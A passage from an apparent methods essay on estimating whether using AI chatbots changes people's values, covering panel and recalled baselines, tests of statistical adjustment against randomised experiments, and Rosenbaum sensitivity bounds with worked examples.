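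Tennant and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated Lord's example with a true effect of 6 kg. Comparing changes in weight gave an estimate of zero. Adjusting for September weight gave 6 kg when the simulated scales were perfect, 7.8 kg when they were noisy, and 7.0 kg with the average of two noisy measurements. The bias from noisy measurement could be considerable for values, because the European Social Survey's value scales are not very consistent.

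In the third row, the gap between future users and non-users grew from 4 points to 7 in the year before anyone used AI, and by another 3 points in the following year. Comparing changes attributes those last 3 points to AI. Adjustment does worse if β is again 0.8, attributing 4.4 points to AI (10 − 0.8 × 7). Researchers would need two earlier surveys to see that the gap was already growing at the same rate.

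Ding and Li proved that when a larger share of future users than of non-users agreed with a yes-or-no item beforehand, comparing changes never gives a higher estimate than adjusting. If either assumption is correct, the true effect lies between the two estimates or equals one of them. If both are wrong, it can lie outside that range, as in the third row.

Tennant and colleagues recommend comparing changes only in natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the outcome determines who receives the treatment. Their argument is strongest when the outcome influences treatment, as when people start using a chatbot because they feel lonely that month. With values, however, a stable taste for independence may lead people to use AI and also shape their answers in every survey. If so, the second row is closer to reality, and comparing changes could be more accurate. Researchers who study values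 should report both estimates and collect at least two rounds of answers before people start using AI.

### A Pew analysis without earlier attitudes

Most surveys of AI users have no earlier answers from the same people. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 4,538 US adults from August 2024. They examined whether people who used generative AI expected it to have a better or worse effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which is an opinion about AI rather than a value.

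After adjustment for age, gender, race, education, income, place of residence and political ideology, users were more optimistic than non-users. Their odds of giving a more negative answer were about 42% lower (coefficient −0.539). This gap was slightly larger than the gender gap, in which women were more pessimistic than men.

Rafe and Das had no data on people's opinions from before they used AI, and they acknowledge that optimism could have led people to use it. Two people of the same age, education and politics could easily have had different expectations of AI in 2021. The analysis also left out the survey weights, so the estimate may not hold for all US adults. The analysis shows that demographic differences don't explain the whole gap in optimism, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is an effect of using AI.

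### A 12-month panel on chatbots and loneliness

Folk and Dunn (2026) measured the same people repeatedly in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, but their outcome was loneliness rather than values. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys over 12 months, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as companionship or advice on life decisions.

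People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People whose social use of chatbots increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. A survey run only once, such as the Guangzhou one, could not have separated these two patterns.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with one question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant decline in connection. Chatbots may affect emotional isolation but not social connection more generally, or the contrast could be due to measurement error. If lonely people turn to chatbots and a single question measures their loneliness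 poorly, adjusting for their answers will leave some of the earlier difference in loneliness between users and non-users, and that difference will look like an effect of use.

The surveys also asked about major life events, such as moving home, a break-up or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that these events did not predict more chatbot use later. These events are therefore a less likely explanation here than in the Replika study, which did not record them, although other events could still matter. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

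### Panels that could supply prior values

A panel study of values would need a values questionnaire, a record of when each person started using AI, and answers from before that date. Two existing panels have some of these.

IWM Tübingen's *Database API Reference* (2025) documents the research institute's six-wave panel. Every wave records whether people use a language-based AI system, so researchers can identify those who started partway through and use their earlier answers as a baseline from before they used AI. Every wave also covers loneliness, attitudes to AI and non-users' reasons for not using it. The first wave includes a personality test. Its score for openness to experience is the closest of these measures to a prior value, but the test is not a values questionnaire, and the score's internal consistency is modest (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68). A scale called "need satisfaction: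 morality" covers how people feel when they interact with AI, not their lasting moral judgements.

The European Social Survey's CRONOS-3 panel surveyed people in 11 countries in five waves in 2024 and 2025. According to CESSDA (2026), the share who used AI for tasks such as writing at least several times a month ranged from about 17% in Hungary to about 31% in Austria. The main European Social Survey includes Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire, so researchers would have prior values for any panel members who answered it before they used AI, if they could link the two sets of answers. However, researchers can't tell from frequency of use when someone started.

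Neither panel can provide a baseline for people who were already using AI when the panel began. A study of those who started later would describe only late adopters, who may differ from the people who tried chatbots in 2022 or 2023. A baseline for early adopters would have to come from an older survey.

### Recalled baselines

Researchers without an earlier survey can ask people to recall their earlier values. Balceraite, Vindaca and Usca (2026), in *Pedagogical Interaction and Social Values in Lifelong Learning*, asked 160 adults in Latvia to rate the importance of Schwartz's ten values from 1 to 10, now and as they remembered them from before 2022. None of the ten changed significantly. The average for power rose most, from 4.75 to 5.04, while the average for security went from 8.07 to 8.12.

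This is weak evidence that AI leaves values unchanged. Both sets of ratings came from the same questionnaire, and people may assume that they have always valued what they value now. Balceraite and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how stable people believe their values are. The before-and-after comparison also had no separate group of non-users, so it could not distinguish an effect of AI from the effects of anything else that happened after 2022. About 90% of participants were women, and most had a degree.

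Adjusting for recalled values could hide a real effect, because users report them after they have used AI, which can change what they recall. Suppose that AI raised agreement among younger users in the invented survey from 56% to 66%, that non-users stayed at 56%, and that everyone remembers having always held their present view. The recalled baseline would then be 66% for users and 56% for non-users. Among people with the same recalled answer, users and non-users would give identical answers now, so the estimated effect would be zero.

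## Adjusted comparisons checked against randomised experiments

A survey cannot show whether adjustment has removed all confounding, but a randomised experiment can provide a benchmark. Researchers working on other subjects have replaced an experiment's randomised control group with people who were not randomly assigned, adjusted for differences between the groups, and compared the result with the experiment's. The difference between the two results estimates the bias remaining after adjustment, although it also reflects sampling error in both.

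### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known test of this kind in 1986. A US programme called National Supported Work offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, and randomly assigned about half of the applicants to a control group. Among the men in LaLonde's data, training raised 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the regression methods of the time. Many of the new estimates were large and negative, which would mean that training had lowered the men's earnings. Their standard errors were modest, so researchers could not have seen the problem from the regression output alone.

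The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, they earned about $14,000 on average in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with about $3,000 for the trainees. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, tried ten modern estimators on the same data, including matching, weighting, entropy balancing and doubly robust methods. They also used a smaller sample that the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba assembled in the 1990s, limited to men whose 1974 earnings are known. In the table, "trimmed" means that Imbens and Xu removed men who had no close counterpart in the other group.

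| Comparison group for the trainees | Experimental result | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, 1974 earnings known | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the experiment |
| First survey, 1974 earnings known, trimmed | $1,911 | All close to the experiment |
| Second survey, 1974 earnings known | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, 1974 earnings known, trimmed | $306 | All negative |
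| Either survey, LaLonde's original men | $886 | Mostly negative, even with good overlap |

The success in the first two rows is impressive because the unadjusted difference between trainees and the men in the first survey was −$8,497. Many later papers on new methods used the same combination of data, and Imbens and Xu suggest that this may have given researchers a false sense of confidence. In the other rows, the same estimators did much worse on the same programme. An extra year of earnings data may explain part of the difference, but the smaller sample also contains different men, more of whom were unemployed before the training.

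Trimming made the estimators agree with one another in every case, but it brought them close to the experimental result in only one of the two surveys. So if matching, weighting and regression all estimate a 10-point difference between AI users and non-users, their agreement is evidence that the groups overlap well, not that unmeasured confounding is absent.

The average effect was also easier to recover than how the effect differed between people. In the experiment, the estimated effect of training ranged from −$236 to $3,817 depending on a man's characteristics. With the first survey as the comparison group, the range was −$5,667 to $7,102 before trimming, even though the average was about right. A survey could likewise estimate the average effect of AI on users' values correctly but misidentify which users had changed.

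### Age, sex and ethnicity are not enough

In LaLonde's test, the survey men differed from the trainees and also answered different questionnaires in different places, so the test can't separate these two problems. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, avoided this by randomising the method of assignment. They gave 445 US psychology students a long set of tests and questionnaires, then randomly divided them into two groups. They randomly assigned each student in one group to 15 minutes of training in either mathematics or vocabulary, and let students in the other group choose. Everyone attended the same sessions and took the same final test.

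Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people on Facebook share a link because they have seen a friend share it. Facebook had hidden a small, random fraction of such posts from people who would otherwise have seen them. People shared the link 0.019% of the time when the post was hidden and 0.130% of the time when it was not, or 6.8 times as often. To test adjustment against this result, Eckles and Bakshy ignored the hidden posts and used people who had never come across the link as the comparison group.

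| | Experiment | No adjustment | Demographics only | Demographics and earlier skills, preferences or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from maths training (points out of 18) | 4.01 | 5.01 | 4.84 | 3.85 |
| Gain from vocabulary training (points out of 30) | 8.25 | 9.00 | 8.77 | 8.21 |
| Sharing after seeing a friend's post (times as likely) | 6.8 | 28.5 | about 22 | 8.9 |

The demographic characteristics were sex, age, marital status and ethnicity for the students, and age and gender for the Facebook users. Adjusting for them did little to reduce the bias in either study. The students' propensity score looked excellent by the usual checks because it balanced the few characteristics it included. Many other characteristics remained unbalanced, and a researcher who had not recorded them could not have noticed.

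The two rows about students are weaker evidence than they seem. The difference of 1.00 point between the students who chose and those who did not has a standard error of about 0.65, so it could be due to chance. Eckles and Bakshy make this criticism, and Shadish and colleagues call the evidence of a difference borderline. Shadish and colleagues' estimates that regression removed 84% of the bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary are therefore uncertain, because the bias itself may have been smaller or larger than it appeared. The Facebook study doesn't have this problem because it had hundreds of millions of observations.

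Age and education have the same role in most surveys of AI users as these demographic characteristics had here. They are a little more informative, and age differs more between AI users and non-users than it did between students who preferred words and those who preferred numbers. Even so, an effect estimate that adjusts only for demographics deserves little trust.

### Earlier measures of the outcome

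In the Facebook study, the most important characteristic to adjust for was the number of links a person had shared from the same website in the previous six months. Adding it to age and gender cut the overestimate from 231% to 31%. When Eckles and Bakshy left it out and adjusted for everything else they had, including how often each person had shared links from 3,703 other websites, they got a relative likelihood of 11.6, which is 71% too high. Adjusting for the full set of 3,719 variables, including that characteristic, gave 7.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from the experimental result.

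People who often read a newspaper's website tend to have friends who read it too, so they see more of its links, but they would share more of them even without that exposure. Their earlier sharing is a direct measure of their interest in the site, which is only weakly related to age and gender. In a study of values, the equivalent measure is a person's earlier answers to the same values questionnaire.

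Adjusting for earlier behaviour did not help with the websites that were least popular before the study. Hardly anyone had a record of sharing them, and every adjusted estimate was about as wrong as the raw one. Earlier questionnaires exist for values but not for opinions about chatbots, so a researcher who wants to know whether using AI makes people trust it will struggle to find useful survey answers from 2021.

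The students' earlier mathematics scores predicted their later scores well (a correlation of 0.45) but hardly predicted which training they chose (−0.09 with choosing vocabulary). How much they liked mathematics predicted both their later scores (0.47) and their choice of training (−0.36). An earlier measure of the outcome may therefore not be enough if people choose for some other reason that also affects the outcome. This is a reason for studies of AI users to record why people took up or refused AI, as well as what they valued beforehand.

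Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 tests of adjusted comparisons against experiments. They recorded whether each comparison used an earlier measure of the outcome, a local comparison group (such as pupils from the same school district) and characteristics from at least four areas of life. Bias was smallest on average, and varied least, in comparisons that had all three. The probability that the estimate from such a comparison was within 0.10 standard deviations of the experiment's estimate was 59% to 83% in their more cautious analysis and 86% to 100% in the other.

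These figures are encouraging, but most of the 39 tests concerned academic achievement, which an earlier test score predicts very well. Different studies also contributed to each design, so the designs may not fully explain the pattern. The threshold of 0.10 standard deviations is generous for a study of values. For a yes-or-no item on which people split evenly, it equals 5 percentage points, half the gap that remains in the invented survey after adjustment for age.

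For AI, a local comparison group would be non-users who work for the same employer as the users. This would remove differences in pay, region and working culture. But Gallup found that where everyone has access to AI, many of the non-users object to it. Comparing colleagues could therefore increase the difference in values between the two groups.

### When earlier behaviour does not help

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested adjustment under conditions that should have favoured it, using 663 experiments in which Facebook had withheld an advertisement from a random control group. To imitate an observational study, they dropped the control group and compared people who had seen the advertisement with eligible people who had not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, Facebook's own predictions of who would respond, and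 whether the person had visited the advertiser or bought something in the previous month.

In the typical experiment, an advertisement raised purchases and similar final outcomes by 5%. Matching on the propensity score gave an estimate of 64%, and a doubly robust method based on machine learning gave 24%. For early steps such as viewing a web page, the increase was 29% in the experiments, compared with estimates of 173% from matching and 83% from the doubly robust method. Matching usually improved on the raw comparison, but it removed at least half of the bias in only about four cases in ten. It made the estimate worse in more than one case in ten.

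Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models for the errors. Facebook decides who sees an advertisement through auctions that use constantly updated information about each person, not all of which it keeps. Someone who starts looking for running shoes in the morning may see an advertisement for them that afternoon and buy a pair that night, but the previous month's purchases would not distinguish that person from anyone else. Consistent with this explanation, the errors were larger for campaigns aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

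An earlier values questionnaire would likewise miss anything that changed just before people took up AI. Values probably change more slowly than shopping plans, so the problem should be smaller, but we can only guess by how much because none of these tests used values as the outcome.

Remaining bias also matters more when the true effect is small. The advertisements had small effects, so even a moderate remaining bias made the estimates several times too large. Seeing a friend's post had a very large effect, so a similar bias would have distorted the conclusion less. Suppose that AI use raises agreement in the invented survey by 2 points. Selection bias then makes up 16 of the 18 points in the raw gap. Adjusting for age removes half of that bias and gives 10 points, five times the true effect. Removing 90% of the bias, about as much as the single best characteristic did in the Facebook study,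 would give 3.6 points, still nearly double the true effect.

### Testing an adjustment on answers from before AI

Most researchers have no experiment to compare their estimate with. Imbens and Xu recommend a placebo test, which applies the same adjustment to an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected. Their placebo outcome was earnings in 1975, before anyone in the data had received training. After adjustment for 1974 earnings and the other characteristics, all of the estimators still gave large negative "effects" of training on 1975 earnings, even with the survey data that had seemed to reproduce the experimental result. The close match with the experiment in the main analysis may therefore have been partly luck.

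The main analysis could be sound even though the placebo test failed. It also adjusted for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test had to leave out because they were its outcome. Adjusting for those earnings would fix the problem if they were the missing confounder, but not if the confounder was something like perseverance. Without the experiment, researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

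Some comparisons pass this test. Imbens and Xu applied it to a survey of Massachusetts lottery players in the 1980s, which covered six years of earnings before the players won. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat, perhaps because some had bought more tickets, but after adjustment the prizes had no apparent effect on earlier earnings. This makes the estimated effects on later earnings much more believable.

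For the invented survey, the test could use the earlier answers from the example in which AI had no effect. People gave those answers before they had used AI, but adjusting for age still gives an apparent effect of 12.5 points, so adjusting for age alone is clearly not enough.

To test an adjustment for both age and prior values, a researcher needs two earlier surveys. The researcher treats values in the second as the outcome and adjusts for age and values in the first, as Imbens and Xu did with earnings in 1975 (the outcome) and 1974. In the earlier example where one in ten answers was wrong, two surveys from before AI would reveal the false effect of 3.7 points, so the researcher would know not to attribute a gap of that size in the later data to AI.

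### Experiments in which everyone uses a chatbot

Experiments on AI remove confounding only from the comparison they randomise. In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different chatbot modes, such as text and voice. They measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence on the chatbot, but not values. The assigned modes had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

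Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot estimate the effect of using one, and the first result is not evidence that chatbots are harmless. The second result is observational, because the experiment did not assign how much each person used the chatbot. People who were becoming lonelier may have used it more, a pattern that Folk and Dunn found in their panel. The comparison of heavy and light users therefore needs the same adjustments as a survey and is open to the same doubts.

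### Assigning people to work with or without ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) randomised ChatGPT use. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom and gave them three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it. Everyone then answered questions about AI, government policy and their own political position. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

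The people who worked with ChatGPT became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. They also placed themselves further to the left and became more supportive of government training programmes. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs rose too, but those results were only marginally significant.

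Haslberger and colleagues had expected people to want more government help because using AI would make them fear for their own jobs, but that fear did not increase. They suggest that participants expected to benefit personally but worried about other people. They had not registered this explanation in advance and did not test it directly. The averages also do not show that support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men and fell by about the same amount among women.

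Support for a training programme is an attitude, not a value. Where people place themselves on a left-right scale is broader and usually stable, so the shift there is more surprising. But participants placed themselves immediately after answering the policy questions, and Haslberger and colleagues think that people who had just supported left-wing policies may have described themselves as left-wing to be consistent. There was no later survey, so the experiment can't show whether any of the changes lasted.

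The control group also limits what the experiment can show about non-users. Every participant already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not build the chatbot into the survey. Only 30% used it at least once a week, and 23% never used it. The estimate is therefore the effect of one session on people who had already signed up for ChatGPT, many of whom had tried it. It could understate the effect on beginners, and it leaves out people who refuse to use AI on principle.

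Even with these limits, the experiment suggests that AI use probably accounts for some of the gap in optimism about AI that Rafe and Das found between similar users and non-users, since less than half an hour with ChatGPT improved opinions. It also suggests that political leaning may be partly a result of using AI, so researchers should adjust for people's politics before they started using it.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

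The Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues comes closest to measuring moral values. Its chatbot had a larger effect when it argued for stricter judgements than when it argued for leniency. Twenty-six participants had rated a scenario below the middle of the nine-point scale and completed the later survey. Their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 about two weeks later. Conversations with a second chatbot, instructed to avoid moral subjects, left the average at 5.4 throughout.

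Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The effect on how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoer was weak and inconsistent. If the conversations had changed participants' underlying moral outlook, one might expect the punishment they wanted to change along with the blame they assigned, although Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, not punishment.

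None of this gives the effect of ordinary use, for reasons that a bigger sample would only partly fix:

- The researchers chose the direction. A chatbot without such instructions might push in either direction, or in different directions for different people, and the average effect could be zero.
- The conversations were about the very scenarios that participants then rated again. A change in the rating of a manager who promotes a relative is not a change in how much someone values fairness in general.
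- The sample was small and young. Of the 53 participants, whose average age was 23, 47 returned after two weeks. The researchers had planned the study to detect large effects, and when small studies find significant results, they tend to overestimate their size.

Like chatbots in everyday use, the neutral chatbot did not try to persuade anyone, and it had no effect. But it avoided moral subjects, whereas people ask ordinary chatbots for advice about right and wrong.

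### A test for general values

Three studies of AI users come closest to a direct comparison. Kero and colleagues measured general values but had no earlier answers to adjust for. Yuan and colleagues used matching but studied mood and loneliness. Haslberger and colleagues randomised AI use but asked about policy. None compares the general values of AI users with those of non-users matched or weighted on prior values, so none provides an adjusted estimate to check against an experiment on values.

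The design that Shadish and colleagues used for mathematics and vocabulary could fill the gap. Researchers would recruit adults who do not yet use chatbots and ask them about their values twice. A lottery would decide who in one half of the group gets a year's access to a chatbot, and people in the other half would choose for themselves. If adjusting for earlier answers made the choosers' results match those of the lottery group, that would be good evidence for using the same adjustment in ordinary surveys.

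Such a trial would be much harder to run than a trial of 15 minutes of teaching. Some people who lost the lottery for access would use a free chatbot anyway. People who object to AI on principle would probably decline to take part, because they might be told to use it. The result would then apply to people willing either to use AI or to go without it, and adjustment may work better for them than for the refusers in an ordinary survey's comparison group.

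## Rosenbaum bounds

Without a randomized trial, researchers can't rule out unmeasured confounding, but they can calculate how much of it a finding would withstand. Paul Rosenbaum published a method for doing this with matched data in 1987. If matching had removed all confounding, the two people in each pair would have been equally likely to be the one who used AI. Rosenbaum's method allows those odds to be unequal, and calculates how unequal they would have to be before the finding could stop being statistically significant.

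### The model for one pair

Take two people with the same measured characteristics. Let e₁ and e₂ be their true probabilities of using AI, which may also depend on things nobody recorded, and let o₁ and o₂ be the corresponding odds, e/(1 − e). The model limits how far apart the odds can be:

1/Γ ≤ o₁/o₂ ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no unmeasured confounding. If Γ is 2, one person in a matched pair may have up to twice the other's odds of using AI, for example because their probabilities are 67% and 50%. Researchers try a series of values for Γ, rather than estimating it from the data, and see how the result changes.

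In a matched pair, exactly one person is a user. The chance that it is the first person is

e₁(1 − e₂) / (e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)) = o₁/(o₁ + o₂).

This chance equals Γ/(1 + Γ) if the first person's odds are Γ times the second's, and 1/(1 + Γ) if the second person's odds are Γ times the first's. The chance must therefore lie between these two limits, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows.

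Suppose AI has not changed anyone's answer. If one person in a pair agrees with the survey item and the other disagrees, the same person would have agreed whichever of them used AI. So the chance that the user is the one who agrees also lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). Pairs who give the same answer provide no information, because they would look the same whoever the user was.

### The invented survey

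Matching with a caliper left 600 pairs in the invented survey. If pairing within each age group is random, the two people give different answers in about 290 pairs. Only the user agrees in 175 of these, and only the non-user in 115. The difference of 60 pairs, out of 600, is the 10-point gap.

In the worst case, each of the 290 pairs is a toss of a coin that favours the user with probability p = Γ/(1 + Γ). The largest possible one-sided p-value is the probability of 175 or more successes, which a normal approximation gives from

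z = (175 − 290p) / √(290p(1 − p)).

| Γ | Largest chance that the user is the one who agrees | Expected number of such pairs | Largest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 145 | 0.0002 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 152 | 0.003 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 158 | 0.024 |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 161 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 174 | 0.45 |

The first row is McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no answers. The finding looks very strong in that row but loses significance at a Γ of about 1.25. *On sensitivity value of pair-matched observational studies* (2017) calls this Γ the sensitivity value and says it addresses the objection that a result might be due to bias, much as a p-value addresses the objection that it might be due to chance.

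A Γ of 1.25 is a small bias. It could mean that one person in each pair had a 50% chance of using AI and the other, who was already more inclined to put freedom first, had a 55.6% chance. With a bias of this size, the user would on average be the one who put freedom first in 161 pairs, and the non-user in 129. That would explain a little over half of the 10-point gap, and chance could plausibly explain the rest. Bias alone would explain the whole gap at a Γ of 175/115, or 1.52.

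### Scores instead of yes-or-no answers

Values questionnaires mostly produce scores, and researchers often analyze these with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. They subtract the non-user's score from the user's in each pair, drop pairs with no difference, and rank the rest from smallest to largest difference, ignoring the sign. The test statistic is the sum of the ranks of the pairs in which the user scored higher.

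Suppose the user's score for the importance of self-direction minus the non-user's is +0.2, −0.3, +0.5, +0.9 and +1.1 points in five pairs. These differences are ranked 1 to 5 by size, ignoring sign. The user scored higher in every pair except the one ranked second, so the ranks of those pairs sum to 1 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 13, out of a possible 15. A sum of 13 or more can arise in only three ways: the user scores higher in all five pairs, in all but the first, or in all but the second. If a fair coin decides who scores higher in each pair, each of these has a probability of 1/32, so the p-value is 3/32, or about 0.09.

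With hidden bias, each rank's chance of counting towards the sum is at most Γ/(1 + Γ), as in the formula in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026). When Γ is 2, this maximum is two-thirds, and the p-value rises to 32/243 + 16/243 + 16/243 = 0.26.

Researchers can also use this test to get a range of effects. They subtract a supposed effect, such as half a point, from every user's score, rerun the test, and keep all the effects that it doesn't reject. *The Contribution of the Internet to Promoting Mental Health for Older Adults*, a Chinese survey that measured mental health and not values, estimated the difference associated with internet use at 0.152 if there was no hidden bias. At a Γ of 2, the estimate could range from 0.042 to 0.259.

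### Separating the effect on AI use from the effect on values

Γ describes a confounder's link with AI use but not its link with values. *Amplification of Sensitivity Analysis in Matched Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Silber, 2009) translates Γ into two numbers. If one person in a pair has an unrecorded trait and the other does not, the trait multiplies that person's odds of being the AI user by Λ′ and their odds of being the one who agrees (or scores higher) by Δ. The prime distinguishes Λ′ from Λ, which measures something different in another model.

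The user is the one who agrees if the person with the trait both uses AI and agrees, or does neither. The chance of this is

Λ′/(1 + Λ′) × Δ/(1 + Δ) + 1/(1 + Λ′) × 1/(1 + Δ) = (ΔΛ′ + 1) / ((1 + Δ)(1 + Λ′)).

The chance that the non-user is the one who agrees is (Δ + Λ′) over the same denominator. Dividing the first chance by the second gives

Γ = (ΔΛ′ + 1) / (Δ + Λ′).

A trait that doubles both the odds of using AI and the odds of agreeing gives a Γ of 5/4, or 1.25, which is enough to make the invented finding lose significance. A trait that triples the odds of use and raises the odds of agreeing by 57% is also enough, as is one that raises the odds of use by 50% and multiplies the odds of agreeing by 3.5. If the trait perfectly predicts who agrees, Δ is infinite and Γ equals Λ′, so raising the odds of use by 25% is enough.

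Religious upbringing, the earlier example, is much stronger than this. Growing up without religion tripled the odds of being a user and, among people under 50, multiplied the odds of agreeing by 5.6. In a pair with different upbringings, the two effects together give a Γ of about 2.1.

The formula doesn't apply to every design. *Patterns of Effects and Sensitivity Analysis for Differences-in-Differences* (2019) derives a different one for difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time. For ordinary pairs, a Γ of 2 can correspond to a Λ′ of 3 and a Δ of 5, but in a difference-in-differences study the same Γ and Λ′ require a Δ of only about 2.65.

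### Why a larger survey helps only up to a point

The invented finding is fragile partly because it rests on 600 pairs. With more pairs and the same gap, it would stay significant at higher values of Γ, but only up to a limit that Rosenbaum (2004), in *Design sensitivity in observational studies*, called the design sensitivity. To calculate this limit, researchers suppose that the effect is real and that there is no hidden bias, although they could never know this from the data. As the sample grows, the probability of a significant result approaches one at any Γ below the limit and zero at any Γ above it (*Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies with Continuous Exposures and Binary Outcomes*, 2024).

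For a yes-or-no item, the limit is the number of pairs in which only the user agrees divided by the number in which only the non-user agrees. This ratio is 1.52 in the invented survey. The table shows the highest Γ at which a finding would stay significant if the answers came out exactly as expected. It assumes that without AI, 56% of younger people and 36% of older people would agree.

| True effect of AI | 600 pairs | 6,000 pairs | 60,000 pairs | Limit |
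|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| 5 points | 1.01 | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.23 |
| 2 points | Not significant | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

If AI raised agreement by 2 points, researchers could not distinguish that effect from a hidden difference of 9% in the odds of using AI, even if they surveyed every adult in a country. A real but small effect on values may therefore fail a demanding sensitivity analysis at any sample size.

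Rosenbaum found similar limits for scores. With five untreated people matched to each treated person, the design sensitivity was 1.21 for an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, 2.58 for half a standard deviation and 6.59 for a full one. In another example with 200 matched sets and an effect of half a standard deviation, the chance of a significant result fell from nearly 100% at a Γ of 1 to 28% at a Γ of 2.

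The design of a study can raise the limit. In Rosenbaum's example with the half-standard-deviation effect, increasing the dose by half raised it from 2.58 to 4.06. Combining three equally affected outcomes raised it to 5.05 if they were otherwise unrelated, but only to 3.16 if their correlation was 0.5. A study of AI could use both methods by comparing non-users with people who use chatbots every day, and by measuring several values that AI should change in a predictable direction. But heavy users probably also differed more from non-users before they started using AI, so a study that compares extremes may have more hidden bias, even though it can withstand more.

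The limit for a yes-or-no outcome is roughly the odds ratio among similar people, so it is easy to work out for published studies that did not report Γ, including the following two, which did not measure values. The January 2026 study by Perlis and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.29 for depression among daily AI users, so a matched version could not have withstood a Γ above about 1.29, even with millions of participants. Rafe and Das found a gap in optimism about AI that corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7. A confounder that tripled the odds of both AI use and optimism could nearly explain that gap.

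### Values of Γ in published studies

The link between smoking and lung cancer is the classic example of a robust finding. Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026) reanalysed a 1964 study that matched 36,975 heavy smokers to non-smokers, in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*. In 122 of the pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. The finding holds up to a Γ of 5.6. Rosenbaum cites a study linking coffee to heart attacks that was sensitive to a Γ of only 1.3, about the same as the invented survey.

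Recent studies report values across this whole range. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, which compared two prostate cancer drugs, found an average of 1.14 over 26 significant effects. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, which studied whether people copy what a companion buys, found values from 1.43 for a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for a condiment with lunch.

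Two applications involve AI, though neither measured values. Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025), in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, evaluated a student support scheme at a New Zealand university. A machine-learning model estimated each student's probability of completing a degree, and staff used the estimates to decide whom to email, phone or text. The researchers matched supported students (1,859 in all) to similar students on the same programme who received no support. Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year (95% interval 0.17 to 1.34). This result stayed significant at a Γ of 2.5, as did the results for two measures of grades.

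Susnjak and colleagues tried no Γ above 2.5, so the changeover point could be higher. But 2.5 may also be too high, because their matching could use the same comparison student several times, whereas the signed-rank calculation treats every pair as independent. One comparison student with an unusually bad year could count as several pieces of evidence. In their main analysis, the result for failed courses had a p-value of 0.018 before allowing for hidden bias, and a result that close to the threshold would not normally remain significant at a Γ of 2.5. The two analyses weight students differently, which may also explain part of the contrast.

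Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop chatting after a chatbot refuses a request. He paired refused requests with similar ones that the same chatbot had answered. In 6 of the 13 main comparisons, the result withstood a Γ above 3, and the highest value was 6.34. These figures are more reassuring than they would be in a survey of AI users, because whether a chatbot refuses is partly random, and a chatbot sometimes refuses a request and answers an identical one. Kireyev points out that values near 1 often reflected a shortage of pairs with different outcomes. A low Γ can therefore result from a small sample as well as a small effect.

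### How pessimistic the worst case is

The standard calculation assumes that the hidden trait is perfectly correlated with the outcome. In the smoking study, it treats every man who died in those 122 pairs as having the trait that encourages smoking, and every surviving partner as lacking it. Lin and colleagues consider this too extreme for a trait such as a genetic variant, which raises the risk of cancer only modestly, so they allow the correlation to be imperfect. If each man's probability of having the trait, given his outcome, lies between 10% and 90%, the finding withstands a Γ of 14.5 instead of 5.6.

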